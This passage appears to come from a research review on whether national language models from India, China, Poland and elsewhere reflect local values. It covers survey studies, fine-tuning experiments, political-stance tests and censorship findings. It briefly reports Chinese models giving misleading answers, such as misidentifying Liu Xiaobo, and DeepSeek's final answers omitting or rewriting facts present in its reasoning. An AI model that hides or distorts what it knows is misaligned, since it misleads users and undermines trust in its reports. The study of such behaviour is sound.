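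Part of this loss probably comes from Sarvam-M having become worse at the task itself, whatever the country. It scored 14 points below its base even when the prompt stated the rule, which removes the need to know anything about India, and it scored 11 points below on American questions of the same kind. But a general decline doesn't explain why, when the prompt named only the country, its American score rose by 4 points while its Indian score fell sharply. That difference is weak evidence, though, because it rests on only 29 questions.

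### Writing with an Indian model

To test what happens when people use the models, Agarwal and colleagues ended the study by recruiting 115 Indians online and asking each to write four short texts, one each about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Twenty-four wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions as they typed and could accept or ignore them. The suggestions came from GPT-4o for 36 people, from Sarvam-M for 29, and from Sarvam-M with an instruction saying that it was helping an Indian user for the remaining 26.

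The researchers then measured how similar each assisted text was to the unaided texts on the same subject. They converted the texts into lists of numbers with an OpenAI model and calculated the cosine similarity between them. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the instruction.

People who used the Indian model wrote slightly more like unaided Indians than people who used GPT-4o did. The difference is 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.029. The interval should probably be wider, because each person wrote four texts and the statistical model accounts for differences between topics but not between writers. The paper concludes that Indian models preserve Indian writing styles no better than a global model, though "hardly any better" would be more accurate.

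For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai, for example. It did better on festivals, usually suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian. The descriptions remained generic, with phrases like "spices that tell a story", and the texts were no more similar to unaided ones than without the instruction. A one-line instruction therefore did more than local training to make the choice of foods and celebrities Indian. The experiment can't show what local training contributed to the writing, because it compared Sarvam-M with GPT-4o and not with Mistral.

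### Localized models from other regions

Agarwal and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had systematically tested whether regional models reflect the culture of the people they are made for. Studies before and since have put survey questions to individual models from other regions, but usually alongside unrelated general models, as in the tests of Jais and EuroLLM. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT on the map, and Moore and colleagues tested their Japanese model only for consistency.

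The result closest to favourable comes from Poland. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model from the Polish open-source group SpeakLeash, alongside Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They asked each model one WVS question, about the importance of God on a scale from 1 to 10, 100 times for each of 63 profiles, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They then used the Wasserstein distance to compare the answers with those of real respondents who fitted the profile. Because Wave 7 has no Polish data, they used Slovak respondents in place of Poles.

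Converted to the ten-point scale, the average distance from Slovak respondents' answers was 2.2 points for Bielik and 2.8 for Gemma. Bielik was also closer than Gemma to Chinese respondents, but only by 0.2 points, and the two were about equally close to Americans. Bielik, a Polish model, therefore had its largest advantage with Slovaks, the most similar to Poles of the three populations.

This is still weak evidence. Gemma answered 7 for nearly every profile, so beating it required little information about Slovakia. A comparison with Mistral would be more informative, because Bielik has the architecture of a Mistral model. A single question about religion also can't represent Polish values, especially when the respondents were Slovak.

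### Training a model on survey answers

The Indian models' developers did not train them to do well on a values survey. Other researchers have deliberately tried to shift models toward the values of particular populations, and their results help interpret the Indian findings.

The lightest method requires no training. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) put five survey questions in the prompt, each with the majority answer from the target country, and then asked a sixth. Without these examples, Llama 3 8B sometimes or always disagreed with the American majority on 117 of 237 two-option questions. With them, it agreed more often on 73% of the 117. The examples never included the question being tested, so the improvement carried over to other questions. However, this result used the examples worded most like the test question, and randomly chosen examples worked less well. Some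 of the effect may therefore come from the model inferring an answer from a closely related one, for example that friends are important because family is.

Xu and colleagues trained the same model on its own knowledge of other countries. They had it write about 13,000 new questions modelled on those of the WVS and answer each one 19 times, once with no country in the prompt and once as a person from each of 18 countries. They then trained the model on the 62,127 cases in which naming the country changed the answer. Its average score on the WVS itself across the 18 countries rose from 66.2 to between 67.3 and 68.0 out of 100. The score for India rose from 63.1 to at most 64.0. Without this training, the model scored 69.3 for India when given five real Indian answers in the prompt, as in Choenni and Shutova's method, but the same technique lowered its American score from 70.3 to 65.0.

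Czolgowski and Iyasele trained models on real survey answers and checked the effect on a question they had left out. For Bielik and Qwen3, they picked the five profiles each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen3. They trained each model on the most common answers that people with these profiles had given to roughly 200 WVS questions, leaving out everything about religion. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. Training Bielik on 1,180 examples took 14 minutes. They then asked both models again how important God was.

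The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and people's, in points on the ten-point scale. It converts the study's normalized figures.

| Model and profiles | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik: 5 American profiles used in training | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Bielik: 12 other American profiles | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Bielik: 23 Slovak profiles | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Bielik: 23 Chinese profiles | 1.6 | 2.3 |
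| Qwen: 5 Chinese profiles used in training | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen: 18 other Chinese profiles | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen: 23 Slovak profiles | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen: 17 American profiles | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Bielik's answers moved half a point closer to those of the Americans it was trained to resemble, on a subject its training data never mentioned. The study takes this as proof that the model learned transferable cultural patterns. The other rows suggest a simpler explanation, that Bielik began to give higher ratings for everybody. This made its answers more accurate for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, and less accurate for the Chinese, 52% of whom give God the lowest rating. Its answers didn't improve at all for the 12 other American profiles, which is hard to explain if the model had learned what Americans are like.

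Before training, Qwen mostly rated the importance of God at 7 or 8, even when answering as a Chinese person. After training on the answers of some of the world's most secular people, it rated God's importance even higher. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to the model's small size (4 billion parameters) and its earlier safety training, but they tested neither explanation. Both models' answers clearly changed, but neither model moved specifically toward the country whose answers it was trained on.

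### Better scores from fewer answers

Even when training on survey answers improves the match, the model may not express a country's values. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on the WVS answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. They then tested whether the models could predict the answers of 80 other people per country from their age, sex, region, education, class and marital status. On questions with ordered options, close predictions earned partial credit.

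Alignment rose for all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The models were trained and tested on the same 31 questions, so the study can't show whether the gain would extend to other questions.

The researchers also measured diversity, meaning how much a model's answers to the same question differ when it answers for people from different countries. If S is the similarity of two answers, the score is the average of 1 − S, multiplied by 100. The real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. After one version of the training, Gemma 2 scored only 0.5. It predicted people's answers slightly better than before, but gave practically the same answer for people from Nigeria, Russia and New Zealand.

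This works because one well-chosen answer can match many people. Before training, the models used an average of 2.1 to 2.7 different options per question. Afterwards they used 1.1 to 1.7, compared with 3.6 for the human sample. Most of the models also chose the most popular answer more often than people do. On a question about trust in people of other nationalities, nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" for everyone, though 27% of the human sample had chosen that answer and 54% had chosen "trust somewhat". By the study's own scoring, the models would have done better to answer "trust somewhat" every time.

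Comparison with the human figure of 37.9 slightly overstates the loss, because that figure comes from comparing individuals, who would disagree even if their countries had identical values. Some of the models' diversity before training may also have been noise. But neither explains a fall to below 11, which leaves too little variation for the models to distinguish 14 countries.

Localization is most likely to worsen a model's match with people whose opinions differ from the majority's. For the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst, training on all 14 countries reduced Qwen2.5's score from 51.5 to 37.6. Zhang, Xu and Zhang say that this happened in all the model families, but in their own figures three of the six models improved. When they left the United States and Australia out of the training data, all six did worse for this group.

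A developer who trained a model for a single country, such as India, could improve its alignment score in the same way. The model would give the most common Indian answer to each question and never express a minority view. It might match the answers of Pakistanis or Nigerians just as well.

### What the deliberate attempts imply for localized models

A localized model may show no gain because its training did not give it local values or because the questionnaire cannot detect them. The experiments with survey answers count against the second explanation. In those experiments, 14 minutes of training moved answers to a question about God by half a point, so the method can detect a change of that size. Answers to the opinion questions also changed considerably in all four Indian pairs, but they did not move clearly toward India in particular. The problem is therefore probably in the training.

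However, training on survey answers teaches a model the format of the test as well as its content, while training on millions of Hindi web pages gives it no practice with that format. A questionnaire could therefore detect the effects of deliberate training and still miss some of what a model learns from ordinary local text. The two September 2026 studies also used different scores from the one used in India.

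The examples used to train the Indian models give a more direct reason to suspect the training. Agarwal and colleagues read the technical reports and found that nearly all the models relied on example requests and answers that were either translated from English or very few compared with the Western text in pretraining. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English examples. A model can learn excellent Hindi from a translated American answer about planning a wedding, but it will learn little about Indian weddings. The native Hindi material, such as 6,000 articles from the how-to site WikiHow, was limited.

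An experiment by Jinnai (2024) supports this distinction, as Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise it. A model trained on English data reflecting Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese morality than one trained on Japanese data reflecting Western norms. If this result holds generally, the language of the training text matters less than who wrote it and what they believe.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the main constraint and that a small amount of local data can't offset it. Krutrim-2 is hard to fit with this view. If its developer did pretrain it from scratch in India, it should express the most Indian values of the six models, yet it leans toward the United States about as much as Sarvam-M. Its pretraining text may have been largely English, as Jais's was, in which case the place of training would matter very little. Aya also leans toward the United States, even though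 its training data included a large multilingual collection.

Researchers cannot separate these explanations by comparing finished models, because developers changed the language, content and amount of training text at the same time. They could separate them by training two copies of one base model on equal amounts of Hindi text, one on text written by Indians and the other on translations from English. The two copies would differ only in whose ideas their training text contained. A third copy, trained on unrelated English text, would show how much answers change after any additional training.

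## Differences on political topics

Chinese models rate divorce and casual sex much as American models do, and local training barely moved the Indian models toward Indian opinion. Yet Chinese models often refuse to discuss Chinese dissidents. These findings suggest the narrower hypothesis that national models resemble general models on family, religion and personal morality, but differ from them on matters where a state has an official position.

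To test whether localized models differ more on official matters than on private ones, researchers have to compare answers on both. A Chinese model that differs from GPT on Taiwan supports the hypothesis only if it differs less on divorce. Researchers also have to decide in advance which matters are official, because this varies by country. The importance of God in one's life is a private matter in Germany but an official one in Saudi Arabia, which has a state religion. The classification also depends on the question. In China, a question about belief in God is mostly personal, while one about religious freedom is political.

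Even a clear difference between models on a political topic may not reflect a difference in values. When asked whether Taiwan should govern itself, a model might refuse to answer, which doesn't show what it would otherwise have said. It might instead repeat the Chinese government's position, but the developer may have added that response for this topic alone. If the model gave national unity more weight than general models do, it should also do so when asked about Scotland or Catalonia.

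### How models describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, with prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They avoided questionnaires because models answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently. From a database of people with Wikipedia pages, they selected figures who were born after 1850, were alive or had died after 1920, and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Each model wrote its descriptions in whichever of these languages it supports.

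In a new conversation, the same model then read its description and judged what the writer probably thought of the figure, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from 0 to 1. They also tagged the figures by political position, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, using 61 tags adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos. A model's score for a tag is its average rating of the figures with that tag.

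The first prompt resembles what an ordinary user might type, which is an advantage over a forced choice. The weakness is that each model rates its own text. A Chinese model might rate a description of Mao Zedong as neutral when an American model would rate it as positive, so the ratings depend on both what a model writes and how it judges the text.

The scores differed most along an axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which captured 54.7% of the variation. A second axis, which separated criticism of China from support for a multipolar, free-market world, captured 11.3%. Answers in English, French and Spanish were toward the progressive end of the first axis, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were toward the conservative nationalist end. Models answering in Chinese were relatively favourable to China's supporters, and models answering in Russian were relatively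 critical of the West.

Buyl and colleagues found that the region of a model's maker affected its answers in broadly the same way as using that region's main language, and that the two together had a stronger effect than either alone. They show this by comparing Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people whom the American models rated more favourably by the widest margins were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

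The hypothesis predicts these differences, but Chinese models also differed from one another. Baidu's model was more favourable to central planning than Alibaba's, and the two were on opposite sides of the Chinese group in how they viewed China and Russia relative to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest this is because Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. Both companies work under the same government, so official positions can't be the only influence on their models.

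### Gulf, Russian, European and Indian models

The study's results for other regions fit the hypothesis less well. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, stood out more than the models from any other region, and they did so on social values as well as affairs of state. They were relatively unfavourable to figures tagged with equality, minority groups, and freedom and human rights. If this difference is real, it is evidence against the first half of the hypothesis, unless the Gulf states' positions on religion and social matters also count as official.

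But the same two models were also relatively favourable to figures involved in corruption, which is unlikely to be any government's official position. Both results might arise because these models rate everyone similarly. To compare regions, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each tag and then each region's average. Suppose that one group of models rates human rights activists 0.80 and corrupt politicians 0.40, while a second group rates them 0.65 and 0.55. The averages for the two tags are 0.725 and 0.475. After subtraction, the second group scores −0.075 for activists and +0.075 for corrupt politicians, so its models appear to favour corrupt politicians even though they rated activists higher.

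Jais's answers to the WVS questions it answered were closest to those of Germans and Americans. That may have been a different version of Jais, but the contrast suggests that a questionnaire and a description of politicians can give very different impressions of a model.

The three Russian models were relatively favourable both to figures who supported the United States and to figures who opposed it, which doesn't look like following a government line. The clearest European case is Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. When prompted in French and Spanish, it was an outlier at the progressive end. It may differ in the direction its developers intended, without reflecting any government's position. However, Teuken has only 7 billion parameters and was not an outlier in every language.

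Buyl and colleagues did not test an Indian model. The closest evidence comes from a foreign policy question that Agarwal and colleagues asked Sarvam-M, about the danger from Iran. The model's answers resembled those of Americans rather than Indians. This evidence is only indirect because it compares the model with the Indian public, not the Indian government.

### Writing about American and Chinese issues

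Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the effect of a model's origin from that of the prompt's language. They collected 13,374 news articles, grouped them by subject, and picked 30 issues concerning China from American news and 30 concerning the United States from Chinese news. The issues included China's control over Tibet and the American approach to gun violence. They inserted each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel, in three framings and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts.

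Two American models and two Chinese ones answered every prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into five stances, from entirely supportive of the issue to entirely critical, with a separate category for refusals. The researchers chose Gemini because its labels best matched human judgements on a sample of 500 texts.

The table shows the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from the stance shares that Lim and Röttger report.

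| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

On China issues, switching from English to Chinese raised net support by an average of 26 points for the American models and 42 for the Chinese ones. The models' country of origin made a smaller difference, of 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese. On US issues, language had a much smaller effect than origin. The American models were more supportive than the Chinese ones by 13 points in English and 28 in Chinese.

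Lim and Röttger find the same pattern issue by issue. Language had an especially strong effect on texts about Xi Jinping's approach to governance, China's handling of COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance. Origin mattered more than language in texts about American influence in Latin America, US economic policy and the American response to Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. Across all 60 issues, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between origins.

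GPT-4o-mini and Llama were more supportive on US issues when they wrote in Chinese, so the paper's summary that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States is too simple. They were more supportive partly because models wrote more positively in Chinese about almost everything, and partly because the stance concerns the issue, not the country. For example, one of the US issues is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a text that supports this isn't pro-American.

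The models refused at most 5.3% of the requests in any column of the table, so the differences are in what they wrote. That makes the study the best evidence that Chinese and American models take different positions on political topics. But it covers only two models from each country, and Lim and Röttger say they can't separate the effect of a model's origin from the effects of the data and methods its developer used.

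### Chinese rules and how the models respond

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release.

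*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, an Asia research institute in Bratislava, describes two technical standards for testing this. A developer must submit 2,000 test questions covering several kinds of risk, including violations of core socialist values. The model must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

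CEIAS also lists risks such as discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of other people's rights. None of these would give a developer a reason to make a model express disapproval of divorce. A simple explanation for the hypothesis is therefore that the rules require Chinese companies to control their models' political output, but apparently don't require the models to reflect Chinese opinion on private life.

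*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu in *PNAS Nexus*, measured refusals directly. Pan and Xu drew 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia, and put them to four Chinese and five American models in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

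Some answers were more misleading than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Other answers disputed the question or left out the main point, such as the Great Firewall in an answer about internet censorship. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM fell within the American range at about 8%, so refusal rates distinguish Chinese models from American ones better than inaccuracy rates do.

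Weak models or unusual training data could also cause refusals. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, which Chinese search engines do not block. The Chinese models refused much less often on these, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, also refused least. ChatGLM is only one early model, and Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals, but the evidence suggests they did.

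The model's origin affected refusals more than the prompt's language did, whereas in Lim and Röttger's study, language affected stance slightly more than origin did. This is plausibly because refusals mostly come from a developer's deliberate policy, which applies in any language, while stance also depends on the text a model learned from in each language. Refusal rates also depend on what is asked. DeepSeek refused about a third of Pan and Xu's questions about dissidents and protests, but under 4% of Lim and Röttger's writing requests.

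### Official positions on other countries

CEIAS tested whether Chinese models insert official positions into answers about other countries. In April 2026, it asked four of them 40 questions about each of 36 countries and about Taiwan, which it analysed separately. The questions covered subjects from cuisine to political opposition. Claude scored how far each answer drifted from the country in question toward China.

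Excluding Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 English answers (about 10%) were flagged because content about China had displaced a substantial part of the answer. Roughly two-thirds of these barely addressed the country in the question. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon moved on to the Communist Party's leadership and a "shared future for mankind".

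Whether a model answered normally depended far more on the subject of the question than on the country. All four models answered questions about cuisine, geography, history and education normally. On questions about political opposition, Kimi failed 69% of the time and DeepSeek 19%. The table shows the share of flagged answers on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
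| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% |

Such answers look like the result of a rule attached to certain topics rather than a difference in values. A stronger emphasis on national sovereignty would affect what a model said about Australia, but it wouldn't make the model stop discussing the country. Such a rule can also add a statement to an answer. Even when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. CEIAS also cites a finding by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara that DeepSeek's internal reasoning contained sensitive facts that its final answers omitted or rewrote. In those cases, the training or filtering changed the answer without removing the information from the model.

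The exact percentages are less certain because CEIAS ran each question once per language and used an AI model to score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The scoring counts only insertions about China, so a normal answer about Kenyan education doesn't show that a model shares American values on education.

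### State influence on American models

Official positions can reach models through training text as well as through laws like China's, so they can also affect American models. In *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open collection of web text, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the documents shared long passages with these articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the collection.

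They then ran an experiment that closely resembles localization. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an American model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three collections: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two collections had a weaker effect in the same direction.

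After 64,000 articles, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy, while the model trained on ordinary web text still answered that it is. Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is much stronger evidence about causes than any comparison of finished models. The effect also spread to other languages, most of all to traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. A Taiwanese developer who added mainland text to improve a model's Chinese could therefore introduce Beijing's positions unintentionally.

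Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues instead asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. An AI judge found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Human judges chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer 75% of the time on questions about China, and about half the time on other questions.

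The pattern was similar across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Where the press is less free, the models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation. The researchers ran these tests in 2023 and 2024, so the models are old, but Messing, a co-author, reports that newer models reproduce phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

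American models also refuse some political requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The requests, made in March 2026, covered five places that punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second. The report's text gives these rates for eight of the models.

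| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A refusal to criticize Xi Jinping is poor evidence that a model is Chinese, because the two Chinese models don't stand out in these rates. The rates agree with the report's separate table on Taiwan only if some of the labels, including Gemini's and DeepSeek's, are swapped, but DeepSeek wouldn't stand out after the swap either.

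A model's refusal to criticize a leader is also poor evidence that it approves of him. The Oversight Board asked the same models whether users should support each government, whether there were good reasons to protest against it and whether it had done a good job. The models declined to answer 41% of these questions for restrictive governments and 41% for freer ones. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but whenever it answered the question about supporting a restrictive government, its answer was no. The models were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, but they often gave the danger to protesters as the reason.

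### Testing the hypothesis

The World Values Survey can test only part of the hypothesis. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, some items, such as those on political regimes and security, have no Chinese responses, which is one reason the study was limited to personal ethics. If two models gave the same answers on divorce and euthanasia, but one called China a democracy and the other called it an autocracy, the survey would show them as equally similar to Chinese respondents.

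None of these studies tests the same models on both personal morality and official positions. The closest substitute is to compare the Chinese–American comparison on the WVS with Lim and Röttger's study, since both include DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen3. Their scores have different units, but both studies also measured the effect of language, so the effect of origin can be expressed as a fraction of it. On the WVS items, matching origin had about a fifth of the effect of matching language (0.008 against 0.042). On the political issues, it had more than four-fifths of the effect (0.056 against 0.066).

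This is what the hypothesis predicts, although the comparison is rough because the divergence on political issues counts differences in any direction, including ones unrelated to nationality. The percentages in the table of stances show the direction of the differences, and they give a similar result. Averaged over both sets of issues, a model's origin moved net support toward its own country's side by about 19 points, and the language moved it toward that language's country by about 18.

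Chinese models probably differ from American ones far more on politics than on private morality, which fits the hypothesis. Much of the political difference consists of refusals and recited positions, which are weak evidence of values, but the texts in Lim and Röttger's study differ even when hardly any model refuses. The hypothesis is much less certain for other models. The Gulf models may differ on social values too, no state backs Teuken's position, and no comparable political test covers Indian models.

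Lim and Röttger's method could provide the missing test with little change. Researchers could add 30 issues from private life, such as divorce, prayer and care for elderly parents, to the same writing requests and give them to a national model and its base model. For each set of issues, they would calculate the divergence between the two models in the same language, D, and then the difference

D(official positions) − D(private life)

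If the hypothesis is right, this difference will be clearly above zero for models from countries whose governments enforce a position, and close to zero for the rest. To find out whether a national model has different values or only prescribed answers on certain topics, the researchers would need to count refusals separately and include parallel cases such as Scotland and Catalonia.

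## Evidence from exams, advice and open-ended answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from asking models for their opinions, often with a fixed list of answers that can hide a more balanced reply. Most people instead ask models for facts, writing help or advice, so a localized model might suit its users even if its survey answers look American.

These uses depend on different model behaviors, though. Suppose a young Egyptian asks a model whether he should move in with his girlfriend before they marry. The model may accurately describe how most Egyptians regard this, yet rate sex before marriage as "always justifiable" in a survey. Its advice may reflect neither view, for instance if it only helps him plan a talk with his parents. Describing a culture, expressing its values and applying them in advice are separate, and a good result on one doesn't establish the others.

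### Exams and native speakers' ratings

Chae and colleagues mainly tested knowledge. They gave ten models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, taken from citizenship tests, school exams, quizzes and existing test collections. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not a major holiday under the Joseon dynasty. Some questions cover mathematics and science, so the scores don't measure cultural knowledge alone.

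Fifteen native speakers then rated longer texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Some texts answered questions about local customs, such as how a business traveller can avoid improper physical contact in Thailand. Others continued a passage from a well-known national novel. The table shows the exam scores and the ratings for "socio-cultural alignment", meaning how well a text fitted local norms.

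| Language | Model | Exam | Answers | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (China) | 85.3% | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Chinese | GPT-4o | 81.7% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (South Korea) | 71.7% | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Korean | GPT-4o | 87.6% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | 45.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Thai | Llama 3 8B | 47.1% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thai | GPT-4o | 72.7% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
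| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (Sweden) | 61.4% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Norwegian | Llama 3 8B | 62.4% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Norwegian | GPT-4o | 95.0% | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o on the Chinese exam, but HyperClovaX trailed GPT-4o by 16 points on the Korean one. Qwen2-72B's lead appears to be only four questions, since the percentages fit scores of 93 and 89 out of 109. The much smaller Qwen2-7B got the same Chinese score as Qwen2-72B, although it did worse in every other language. Both Qwen2 models may have learned similar questions in training, because the Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public test that Alibaba uses to evaluate Qwen2.

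HyperClovaX did better than the comparison with GPT-4o suggests. On the Korean exam it beat Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model by 14 points and Qwen2-72B by 16, but it did no better than either in the other five languages. Its training in Korean therefore probably gave it extra knowledge of Korea, though GPT-4o had even more.

The Thai and Nordic models have only 8 billion parameters, so their gap to GPT-4o is weak evidence about localization. Llama 3 8B, the model they build on, is a fairer comparison. Typhoon, the Thai model, answered about three fewer of the 227 Thai questions correctly than Llama did, and the Nordic model answered one fewer of the 101 Norwegian questions correctly. Local training made no measurable difference to their exam knowledge. Chae and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kim and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning a model on more Korean text doesn't necessarily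 improve its knowledge of Korean language and culture. The test was somewhat unfair to the Nordic model, however, because its makers are Swedish and there was no Swedish exam.

The ratings reversed the results for both large models. Qwen2-72B no longer led GPT-4o in Chinese, and HyperClovaX's Korean stories were rated the best fit with local norms. But the 15 raters were split across six languages, so each language had two or three, and their agreement was only fair to moderate. Based on the scores, three people seem to have rated the Korean stories. If so, HyperClovaX led because one of them gave it one extra point.

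Typhoon's ratings also show that fluency can improve without better cultural fit. Its Thai answers scored 3.0 for fluency, compared with 1.0 for Llama's, but fitted Thai norms slightly less well. The Nordic model was worse than Llama on both fluency and cultural fit.

Naous and colleagues similarly found in *Having beer after prayer?* (2024) that models trained only on Arabic still favoured Western names and foods in Arabic text. Chae and colleagues cite this finding as a reason not to expect too much from native-language training. One possible explanation is that Arabic text also discusses Western people and products, so a model can learn Western associations without reading any English.

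None of this directly tests values, but the exam results are evidence against a weaker version of the developers' claim, that a local model at least knows its own country best. The Indian writing experiment is further evidence against it, since it found hardly any advantage for Sarvam-M over GPT-4o.

### The same questions as a survey and as advice

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 WVS items on which countries differ widely, posing each as a survey question and as a request for advice. In the survey version, Claude had to reply with only an option or a number. In the advice version, a user described a personal or political dilemma. For example, the question about homosexuality became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out, and whose own parents want him to say that it is wrong.

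A second copy of Claude rated the position implied by each piece of advice on the original survey scale. A human coder checked 40 of the texts and never differed from Claude's rating by more than one point. This agreement is reassuring, but the human and the model may share the same Western assumptions, as Pourdavood acknowledges.

Claude's survey answers showed the familiar Western lean. They correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86) and least with Libya's (0.28), while the United States ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10, while the average in the most accepting country was 9.02.

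Pourdavood concludes that Claude expresses a consistent set of values in both its survey answers and its advice. That may well be true, but the paper doesn't compare the two item by item or report the correlation between them, which would show whether stated and applied values agree. It does report a correlation of 0.98 between survey answers with and without the survey instructions, and one of 0.96 between Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku.

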